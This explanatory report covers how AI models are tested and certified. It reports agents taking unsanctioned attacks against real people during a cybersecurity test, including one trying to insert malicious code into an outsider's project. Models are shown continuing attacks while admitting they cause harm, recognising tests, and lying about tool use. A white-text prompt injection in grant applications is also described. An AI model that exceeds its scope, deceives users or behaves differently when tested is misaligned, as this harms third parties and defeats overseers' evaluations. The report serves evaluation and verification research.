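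These results come from one task, and the author calls them very tentative. The line shows how Fable 5.2 behaves when told about a test, not how often it recognizes one unaided. Still, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of the author's benchmark but did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. A tester who used only the benchmark would probably have been too optimistic.

### Replays of the AISI incident

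In July 2026, AISI gave several models a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The models had access to the real internet, and some safety filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. In the most severe case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an outsider's software project. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

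During that run, Mythos 5 wrote that the project's maintainer was a simulated character. To test whether this belief explained the attack, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the scenario from just before the attack. Agents on long tasks periodically summarize their work and continue from the summary, so the researchers could edit one of these summaries and restart the model from it.

The researchers kept the model, the task, the rest of the summary and the 50-turn limit the same. They varied the number of clarifications in the summary from 0 to 16. Each clarification suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was real. They also replaced misleading words such as "persona" throughout. Another language model, with no internet access, made up the replies to the agent's tool calls, so nothing the agent did could reach a real person.

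The researchers ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. Even with 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs where it prepared an attack as well as those where it attempted one. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

In AISI's replays, the model sampled new tokens and the simulated tools could reply differently, so each run could take a different course. The results therefore estimate the probability of an attack from a given starting point. A bitwise replay of the original run could not have done this, because it would have produced the recorded act every time. With only 25 runs, the estimates are rough. An observed 3 in 25 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%, and 25 out of 25 with a rate as low as 89%.

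These rates also come from a point where Mythos 5 was about to attack. Most runs of the challenge never reached such a point, so the rates are consistent with the 21% for the full challenge. A tester who ran the full challenge only ten times would have had about a 10% chance of seeing no unsanctioned action.

Once the replays included about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its rate of attack didn't fall. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued even though they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. The gap between what models said and did depended partly on the question, and it was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

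So asking the customer-service company's model whether it may reveal a neighbor's delivery date is a poor substitute for watching it handle a case. The model could answer correctly and still disclose the date halfway through a difficult task.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for its belief. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding tool, though many human programmers also have such files. Across all models, every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favored reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but they had no access to the training data to check.

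### Better behavior or better detection?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to see whether the incident was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Opus 4.8 in 8%. Among Anthropic's later models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5.

This looks like rapid improvement, but the later models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the decline came from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests.

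OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had no failures in 500 runs. By the 3/n formula, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.6% at best, and it may be higher because the runs covered only 100 scenarios. The model's reasoning is a bigger concern. When GPT-5.5 didn't go through with an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 could therefore fail in an environment with fewer obstacles.

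GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem. In 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result may overstate what it would do on the real internet. But models also say this when they are wrong, as Mythos 5 did in July. OpenAI has found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work is real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat misbehavior as important evidence even if the model describes the environment as a simulation in its reasoning.

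### Forecasts from real conversations

One way to make tests less recognizable is to build them from real use. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, call their method deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed. Cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
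4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind, and use it to measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

The researchers evaluated the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including hateful content, made-up facts and false claims about using tools. For GPT-5.4, the researchers froze the forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the production data. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

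The method greatly reduced evaluation awareness. On all three measures described earlier (detection when asked, explicit remarks and metagaming), the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates observed later. Over 60 combinations of model and misbehavior, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. A high correlation doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate, because forecasts that were always five times too low would also have a correlation of 1. Repeating an earlier model's rates can also produce a high correlation, because some misbehavior is hundreds of times more common than other kinds, and this tends to stay true from one model to the next. The rates listed for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about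 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

The researchers had anticipated this comparison. Their main preregistered hypothesis, which they filed publicly in advance, was that the forecasts would beat the previous model's rates. They scored each forecast p against K incidents in N replies by the average loss

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N,

which is smallest on average when p is the true rate. The forecasts had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but not on average, so the hypothesis failed (p = 0.66). The table shows why, with rates per 100,000 replies:

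| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method correctly forecast that false claims about tools would triple. But it also forecast changes that didn't happen, and its bad forecast for fabricated facts added a lot to the loss, which gives common misbehavior more weight. An earlier version of the analysis contained a copying error that made the old rate for fabricated facts look worse as a forecast. The researchers corrected it, although this made their own method look worse by comparison.

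Deployment simulation was more useful when behavior changed substantially. Among the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the new rate better than the previous rate did for 8. Across several releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes. For 13 of these changes, OpenAI also had a traditional test, which used prompts that had caused trouble before. The simulation got 12 of the 13 directions right, and the traditional test got 7.

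### Why the largest forecast was wrong

OpenAI uses the term "calculator hacking" for when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that auditing simulated conversations would have revealed it before that release. But for GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

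The error could have come from two places. Users may have sent GPT-5.4 different messages from the ones they had sent GPT-5.2, or the simulation may have differed from the real service. To separate these, Williams and colleagues compared three rates:

- A is the forecast, from GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's old conversations in the simulation.
- B comes from GPT-5.4 answering conversations from its own deployment, also in the simulation.
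- C is GPT-5.4's actual rate in production.

The forecast error is then

A / C = (A / B) × (B / C).

The first factor shows the effect of changed conversations, and the second shows the effect of the simulation environment. They can partly cancel each other out if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

Changed conversations never caused an error larger than about 2.5-fold. For calculator hacking, even a simulation using conversations from the right period would therefore have produced at most about 4 cases per 100,000, compared with the actual 35. The environment must account for the remaining factor of at least eight.

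B and C used the same model, the same graders and conversations from the same deployment, yet the rate of one behavior differed at least eightfold. In the formula y = f(w, s, e, x, r), the remaining differences lie mainly in the settings s, the environment e and the tools. Earlier sections showed that engine defaults can change a benchmark score, and here a mismatch between test and production systems changed how often a model misled its users. A certificate that fixes only the weights and the inputs leaves these differences uncontrolled.

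Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between their sampling pipeline and the one in production, which they have since fixed. Engineers can remove such a mismatch once they find it, but Williams and colleagues found it by comparing the forecast with production data, which a tester doesn't have before release. A certificate could at least require the operator to measure the same behavior after launch and report any difference from the forecast.

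Rates of misbehavior also change while a model is deployed. For the typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. Some of the weekly variation may come from edits to the system prompt. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, and the customer-service company would likewise do better using last week's logs than last year's.

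### What the simulations leave out

The method tests one reply at a time. The earlier part of each conversation contains the old model's replies, and the user never reacts to the new model's reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those experiments used ordinary chats. A slow decline over 50 turns, like the one Salmani and Lewis measured, would be hard to see by testing single replies.

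The traffic was also filtered to exclude business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had opted out of having their data used to improve models. The forecasts apply best to the remaining conversations. The same automated graders were used for both the forecasts and the later rates, so a consistent grading error could make the two agree even if both were wrong.

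Tools are harder to handle because a new model may request a record that the old one never did, and giving an untested model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tool replies, working from about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding sessions. At first, when a detector compared real and simulated continuations side by side, it picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator also had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only network services. The customer-service company would need a similar simulator for its customer records.

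Severe failures may be too rare to appear even in a million simulated conversations. Oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterward could help, as with the rare-event methods described earlier. Oversampling would still miss dangers that arise only when the new model gets abilities or tools that no past conversation involved.

### Testing with public conversations

Outside testers rarely have access to a company's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations. The misbehavior rates estimated from these replies were off from the real production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. The estimates were right about which of two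 models would have the lower rate of a given misbehavior 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without that reasoning, the average error for deceptive and similar behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

An independent tester could therefore tell whether a chatbot makes up facts about 30 times per 100,000 replies or about 300 times, but not whether a new version is 20% better. WildChat may also be less informative about other companies' models, since its users were talking to ChatGPT. The researchers didn't validate it for agents that use tools. A developer could also train a model on these conversations, as with any published test.

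## How can a user check that the certified model is the one answering?

A customer using a chat window can't directly check the hash H in the certificate, because the model's files are on somebody else's machine. The customer sees only a name, such as "Support Assistant", and the company decides which weights, prompt and software to use under that name.

Several methods can narrow this gap. The server's hardware can report which model it loaded, the company can prove mathematically that it ran the certified model, an auditor can recompute some of the answers, or an outsider can look for telltale patterns in the replies. Only the last works without the company's help, and it gives the weakest evidence.

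### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis define this problem formally. An identifier i is a name or a hash. A context C is the set of occasions on which people rely on it, such as every conversation with European customers in June. On each occasion c, the identifier points to a configuration r(i; c), which covers the weights and everything else that could materially affect the certified behavior. The identifier has *referential stability* over C if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C.

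A claim about the system is *bound* if its identifier leads to a configuration and is stable over the context where people use the claim. Otherwise it is *unbound*. An unbound claim may be true of the system the tester examined, but nobody can tell from the identifier whether that system is the one now running.

Suppose the tester certifies "Support Assistant" in January and the company rewrites its system prompt in March. The claim is bound for conversations in January and February but unbound for the year as a whole. Replacing the name with the model hash H wouldn't keep the claim bound, because H doesn't specify the system prompt.

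The definition counts only material differences, so somebody has to decide which differences are material. A driver update might not be material, but OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o clearly was. It made the model excessively agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model had the same name throughout, so researchers who had tested it a week earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied.

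### What OpenAI's system fingerprints show

OpenAI's older programming interface returns a field called system_fingerprint with each response. According to the company's documentation, it identifies the backend configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could work as a stable reference. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they sent the same prompt to six model names in groups of 100 requests. Every request came from the same account and used temperature 0 and a fixed seed. They collected 11,600 responses per name, or 69,600 in all.

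| Model name | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

OpenAI describes the dated snapshots as fixed, but each had at least 37 fingerprints. The fingerprints still carry some information. The general name gpt-4o shared 121 of them with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that gpt-4o pointed to the August version at the time.

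Since the requests never changed, the variation must come from OpenAI's side. OpenAI doesn't publish what the field encodes, so a new value could mean new weights, or just a software update or a different group of machines. The study counted identifiers and didn't report whether the replies differed, so 129 fingerprints are not evidence of 129 models or 129 behaviors. An unchanged fingerprint wouldn't prove much either, because OpenAI fills in the field itself. The company now marks the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

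### Attestation, step by step

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area with encrypted memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can also sign a report of what it loaded there. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the report as

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce).

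The signing key never leaves the chip. The nonce is a random number that the person checking has just generated, so the operator can't pass off an old report as a new one.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use such reports to connect a test result to later answers:

1. The protected environment starts from a published software image and creates a pair of keys. The chip signs a report that contains the hash of the image and the new public key.
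2. The developer and the auditor check this report. The developer then encrypts the weights so that only the environment can read them, and the auditor does the same with the test code and test data. Neither sees the other's files.
3. The environment decrypts and hashes all three, then runs the tests.
4. It signs a statement that links the three hashes to the result R, and publishes it in a public log.
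5. When the company puts the model into service, a protected environment fetches this statement, loads the model and compares hashes. If they differ, it stops.
6. A customer sends an encrypted prompt p. The environment returns the reply x with a signature that covers the model's hash, p, x and R.

In the example, R would be "3,000 of 3,000 passed". A customer who asks about a late parcel would receive a reply and evidence that the weights with hash H produced it.

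*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for whoever receives such a report. The signature must trace back to the chip maker, the measured software must match an approved version, and the nonce must be fresh. Few customers will do these checks by hand, so most will need an app. That app should come from someone other than the company, since a chat page the company controls could show a green tick whatever the result.

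Sokolov tested these checks on an emulated security chip. After Sokolov changed the model's measurement, the report no longer matched the approved values. A replayed report failed the freshness check, and a forged outcome failed the signature check. These results show that the protocol works as designed, but an emulator can't show that real hardware resists attack. The test also used a short stand-in code instead of a real model file.

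Attestation avoids the rounding problem because the signature links a reply to the state of the machine that produced it, so nobody has to generate the reply again to check it. This works for sampled replies as well as greedy ones.

The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues was slow, mainly because the protected environments they used had no GPU. It ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compressed to 4 bits per weight, at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit version on a GPU. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but the paper's price table shows that ratio for an ordinary processor without protection. With protection, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU price of $0.12. Protection accounts for only a factor of 2.2, and the researchers expected a version on suitable GPUs to reduce the total overhead to as little as fivefold.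 By September 2026, Duddu and He described protected environments with GPU support as readily available from the major cloud providers.

### What the hardware has to measure

A report that covers only the startup software shows that an approved engine is running, but not which model the engine loaded. Sokolov points out that including the model takes extra engineering, which not every operator does. Since settings and software affect the reply too, the measurements for the customer-service model should also cover at least:

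- any adapter, and the precision of the weights in memory
- the tokenizer, the chat template and the fixed parts of the system prompt
- the decoding settings and the rules for when a reply stops
- the engine, its libraries and its startup options
- any filter that blocks or rewrites replies, and the code that connects the tools

Customer records change too often for anyone to approve in advance, but the environment can log a hash of the model's input for each reply, which would help in a later dispute.

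Schnabl and colleagues also allow a shortcut for models that don't fit in the protected environment. The environment can compress the full model and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one. The company can then serve the large version and cite tests of the small one. A buyer should treat this shortcut with caution, because the signature doesn't prove that the two versions behave alike. In the prototype, the 4-bit model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit model on a GPU, though the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in.

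### Whom the customer has to trust

Sokolov notes that with attestation, the customer no longer has to trust the company's account of what it runs, but must still trust the chip maker to protect its keys and to have designed the isolation properly. In the prototype, that maker is Amazon, which also operates the cloud. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that attestation doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. If a cloud company served its own model on its own chips and signed the reports itself, customers would essentially still be relying on the company's word.

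Researchers have also broken such hardware. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that read secrets from patterns in encrypted memory, interrupt the protected program at chosen moments, or give the processor false information about where its data is stored. Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws and revoke old software versions, but a customer may rely on a report from hardware with a flaw that no one has discovered yet. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded government.

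Running the same tests on hardware from several makers would make forgery harder, because a liar would have to break every maker's hardware to produce a matching set of reports. It would also make a leak more likely, since one broken environment is enough to expose the weights and the test data. The prototype's key exchange uses an elliptic curve of about 256 bits, the size that the NSA advisory of December 2026 put in doubt. Schnabl and colleagues say that real systems could use post-quantum methods instead.

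### Proving the computation itself

A user can check the model with a cryptographic proof of inference, which does not require a trusted chip. The company publishes a short string, called a commitment, that ties it to specific weights. It then attaches a proof to a reply, showing that those weights produced the reply. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), such proofs could expose a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who tampers with the reply on its way to the user.

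Checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it, as a trick by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds shows. Suppose the company claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. If each has n rows and n columns, repeating the multiplication takes about n³ steps. The checker can instead pick a random list of numbers v and test whether

A(Bv) = Cv,

which takes about 3n² steps. For n = 4,096, that is 50 million instead of 69 billion. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ, because the company didn't know v when it gave its answer. Modern proof systems use more elaborate relatives of this idea, in which the checker doesn't need the weights at all.

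The trick requires exact equality, but floating-point results change with the batch and the chip, so proof systems usually replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers and fixes every rounding step. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does this for three Qwen models with 30 to 32 billion parameters. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a sample of Wikipedia text. For the other two models, benchmark scores stayed within 1.7 points of the originals.

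A proof from Sable therefore concerns a slightly different function from the one most testers would examine. If the tester ran the 3,000 conversations on the ordinary version, the certificate wouldn't cover the provable, whole-number version. The company would need to get that version tested and then serve it to customers, which would also make the results exactly repeatable on any machine.

The overhead of these checks has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) reports the figure in the first row of the table below, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the one in the second. The last two come from Solberg, who compares Sable with FlashProve, the system Anthropic released in November 2026.

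| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose compiler (2025) | Llama 2, 7B | 2,646 seconds per token | not stated |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7B | 388 seconds per inference | 183 kB |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401B, of which each token uses 16B | about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 19 MB |

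The systems in these rows ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things, so the rows show a trend more than a ranking. *DiFR* also repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, whereas Sable produces one proof for the whole text after it is finished.

Proving an answer still costs far more than generating it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same whole-number model, and proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. If all of the company's million daily conversations were that long, proving them would cost $64,000 a day and keep about 1,070 GPUs running around the clock. Proving a random 3,000 of them would cost $192. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites an overhead of 71 to 93 times for FlashProve, measured against ordinary software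 reading the same text.

The systems also differ in how much they reveal about the weights and which parts of generation they check. Sable's proofs leak a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model. At one proof per conversation, the company would reach that number in half an hour, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by Solberg's account it proves only one greedily chosen token by default. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser rule, but it doesn't check sampling, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short. Sable's proofs cover both sampling and the stopping rule.

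Two other designs save time by checking only part of the work. The lightweight protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* has the company commit to every intermediate value and then reveal only the values along a few randomly chosen paths through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, but the protocol can miss cheating that leaves most of the calculation intact.

Song's design keeps the ordinary floating-point model. The company proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation are correct to within rounding error, while the weights and hidden prompts remain secret. If a share σ of the work is wrong, k random checks find at least one bad piece with probability

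1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

For σ = 50%, ten checks would find one 99.9% of the time. Song uses 315 checks, in three groups of 105, because a dishonest company could privately generate huge numbers of proofs and publish only one that happens to pass.

This design guarantees little about small changes. At the default thresholds, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose these thresholds to catch large savings, such as switching to a cheaper model, and says that detecting small tampering with the text is not a goal of the design. But a reply can disclose a neighbor's address in only a few tokens, so such a change could go undetected. Lowering the thresholds to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. The method is still at an early stage, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

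### Recomputing a sample of answers

An auditor who has the weights can run the model again instead of relying on cryptography. Song points out that the auditor also needs the complete conversation and, for sampled replies, the random seed. *DiFR* and an earlier system called TOPLOC work this way and tolerate numerical noise. In TOPLOC, the company records a compact summary of the model's internal values, and the auditor compares it with the values from the rerun.

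A simpler version for greedy replies needs only the text. The auditor feeds the conversation and the recorded reply to the model in a single pass, which gives the logits at every position. A token passes if its logit is the highest or within a tolerance of the highest, say 0.5. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, switching chips typically moved the gap between the top two logits by 0.063, so replies from the certified model should rarely fail. If a cheaper model picks a token outside the tolerance at 2% of positions, the chance that all 300 tokens of a reply pass is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%.

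Because the auditor compares whole replies, this check also catches some changes to the settings. A hidden repetition penalty like the one Pape and colleagues found can lower a logit by more than 1. If that made the engine pick a different token, the token it would otherwise have picked would often be more than 0.5 ahead in the auditor's calculation.

Passing the check shows that the certified model could have given this reply, allowing for rounding, but not which machine wrote it. A company could draft replies with a small model and have the certified one approve each token, which is a common way to speed up serving. Song considers this legitimate as long as every final token follows the committed rule. The tolerance for rounding also lets a dishonest company choose whichever of two nearly tied tokens it prefers. A wider tolerance allows more of these choices, while a narrower one flags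 honest replies from unfamiliar hardware.

Checking 3,000 of a million conversations adds at most about 0.3% to the company's computing. If the company used another model in one conversation out of 1,000, a sample of that size would include at least one of those conversations 95% of the time. The company must commit to its records before the auditor picks the sample, as in the audits of Luck and colleagues. The auditor also needs evidence that the records match what customers received, such as copies submitted by customers.

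The larger obstacle is that customers can't run these checks when a company keeps its weights secret. An auditor with access can run them but will read private conversations, which is a problem if the certificate is about privacy.

### Recognizing a model from outside

Anyone with an account can repeatedly send a hosted model the same questions and compare its answers with the certified model's. Ristea and Mavroudis cite a tool called LLMmap that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight chosen queries. This kind of test costs almost nothing and doesn't need the provider's cooperation. However, its result is a probability, and a small change to a model is harder to detect than a switch to a different model.

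Suppose the certified model answers "Lisbon" 30% of the time when asked to name a city, while a cheaper model does so 40% of the time. To detect a complete switch to the cheaper model four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a user needs about 170 answers. If the company diverts only a tenth of its traffic to the cheaper model, the overall rate rises to 31%, and the user needs about 16,500 answers. Using many different questions helps, but in general detecting a difference one-tenth the size takes about 100 times as many answers.

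Changes in serving software, such as a new engine or an extra marker in the prompt, can also shift the rate of "Lisbon" answers even though the weights are the same. A test sensitive enough to detect 4-bit compression may therefore give a false alarm after an ordinary update. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the variation in OpenAI's fingerprints is enough to defeat methods that equate a model with its distribution of answers. Their data can't establish that, because they counted configurations and didn't measure how far the answers shifted, but a tester still has to find out how much variation is normal.

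A dishonest company that recognizes the test questions can send them to the certified model and everything else to a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest disguising the questions as normal traffic, sending them from varied accounts and locations, and keeping some of them secret. If the answers to the public questions stay the same while those to the secret ones change, the company may have adapted to the test. Ristea and Mavroudis also report that Cai and colleagues, who studied deliberate substitution, found that methods based only on outputs don't reliably detect subtle changes. Fingerprinting is therefore better at detecting accidental changes than at proving that a company is honest.

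### The right model can give the wrong answer

All four methods concern where an answer came from. Bicakci shows the limits of this with a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. Attestation can show that the approved model applied the approved scoring rules to an unaltered application, and that nobody changed the score afterward. It can't show that the score was fair. An applicant might use white text on a white page to hide an instruction to award full marks, and the approved model might follow it while every signature remained valid. Bicakci's design removes such text before the model reads the application, and it keeps a record of what it removed, but that is a separate safeguard, and new tricks may get past it.

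Suppose the customer-service model gives a customer a stranger's address, and the reply arrives with a valid attestation. The attestation proves that the reply came from the weights with hash H, which passed all 3,000 tests. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a user could take such a record to a regulator as evidence that the audit was inadequate.

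## How do established certification schemes handle fixed versions and changes?

Regulators have certified fixed versions of other products for decades, including encryption software, voting machines and medical software, and have had to decide what happens when those products change. Their schemes differ in what object they fix and in what environment, what the tests cover, what voids the certificate, and who checks afterwards, but none relies on a hash alone.

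### Encryption modules

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs messages and generates keys. US federal agencies that need encryption must use modules validated under the FIPS 140 standard. The government treats data protected by any other module as unencrypted, according to *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST runs the validation program with Canada's cybersecurity agency, and more than 1,000 modules have active certificates.

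An accredited laboratory tests each module against the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3. It checks the encryption algorithms by comparing the module's outputs with known correct answers. The public certificate lists the module's version and, for software, the operating environments in which the laboratory tested it, including the operating system and processor.

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) has separate rules for different kinds of change:

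- If a change doesn't affect security, the laboratory confirms this and repeats only the tests that the change touches.
- If it does affect security, the vendor can update the certificate as long as less than 30% of the module's security services change. The same limit applies separately to its algorithms, secret values, self-tests and security states. Changing two of ten services counts as 20%. Above the limit, the module needs a full validation.
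- If the vendor is fixing a publicly listed vulnerability, a faster route is available, and the laboratory checks that the vendor changed nothing else. The old version then normally loses its validation.

An operator with a pinned stack has to choose between a security fix and a certificate. The last rule settles this dilemma, because the owner of a vulnerable version usually can't keep the certificate by refusing the fix.

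When a module moves to an untested environment, the laboratory can repeat the full set of regression tests there, and NIST then gives the same assurance as for the original environment. At the lowest security level, the vendor or user can instead move unmodified software to a compatible system and declare that it still works. The module keeps its validated status, but NIST "makes no statement as to the correct operation of the module" there. A behavioral certificate could make the same distinction when an operator moves weights with hash H to a new engine or chip.

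Certificates stay active for five years, or two for interim validations, in which NIST relies more on the laboratory's work. NIST then moves them to a historical list, and agencies may keep the module in existing systems but shouldn't put it in new ones. NIST's *Validated Modules* distinguishes this from revocation, which ends the validation altogether. An unchanged module can expire because the guidance for using it safely has changed. The vendor can renew it by having a laboratory check it against the current guidance.

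### Voting machines

The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) runs a voluntary federal program to test and certify voting systems. The central step in its *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0* is the "trusted build". A laboratory reviews the source code and records its hashes, erases a computer, installs the programming tools on it, and compiles the code there. The laboratory then hashes the resulting programs and installs them on the system under test. This gives election officials evidence that the tested machine runs programs compiled from the reviewed code and that the published hashes match those programs.

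The manufacturer also has to supply a tool, such as a bootable disk, for comparing the files on a machine with the certified hashes. For hardware, officials typically compare the circuit boards with detailed photographs.

The EAC certificate covers only the configurations it lists, and any unauthorized modification, however small, voids it. In June 2026, for example, the EAC approved a new power cord for a ballot-marking device in a change order that listed 17 versions of the manufacturer's system. To count as minor, a software change must be confined to a discrete component, leave the vote-counting logic unchanged, and take a laboratory less than about 100 hours to review. For anything larger, the laboratory tests the changed parts and whatever they affect, and the system gets a new certification number.

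If a voting system can't be used in an imminent election without a modification, the EAC has an emergency procedure that can let the manufacturer install the modification and finish the tests afterwards. Until then, the manufacturer may not describe the modified system as certified. An AI operator could likewise install an urgent security patch at once and suspend the certificate until the tests are complete.

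The EAC also checks machines in the field, but only by invitation or with permission. The EAC's *Cochise County Elections Department, AZ Hash Verification Project Report* (2026) describes a visit in which county staff checked all 23 polling-place scanners, the central scanners and seven randomly chosen ballot-marking devices while federal staff watched. In a review of Benton County, the EAC (2026) found that the server hashes matched. Such checks seem fairly rare. The EAC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records 48 requests for hash values in a year, from two townships and 30 of the country's more than 3,000 counties, though officials who already had the hashes may have checked without asking again.

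A matching hash doesn't show that a voting machine is set up correctly for a particular election's candidates and ballot layout. Officials therefore also run test ballots before each election and confirm that the machine counts them as marked. A chatbot's system prompt is comparable to this election-specific setup.

Manufacturers must report malfunctions within 15 business days, and the EAC can withdraw a certificate. Some schemes do not include such follow-up. *Voting Systems Certification Program* (2021), from the test laboratory SLI Compliance, describes certifying a product type from a sample. The international standard does not require later surveillance for this type of certification.

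One certificate can also depend on another. In June 2026 the EAC (2026) ruled that encryption modules in systems seeking certification under its newest guidelines must have active NIST certificates. But all modules validated under the older FIPS 140-2 were due to move from active to historical status that September, with no way to renew them. A manufacturer partway through testing could have had to choose between an expensive redesign and no certificate. The EAC's *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules* (2026) therefore allows case-by-case exceptions for applications submitted before January 1, 2027.

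### Medical software and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products that are more like language models, because manufacturers want to retrain them on new data. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

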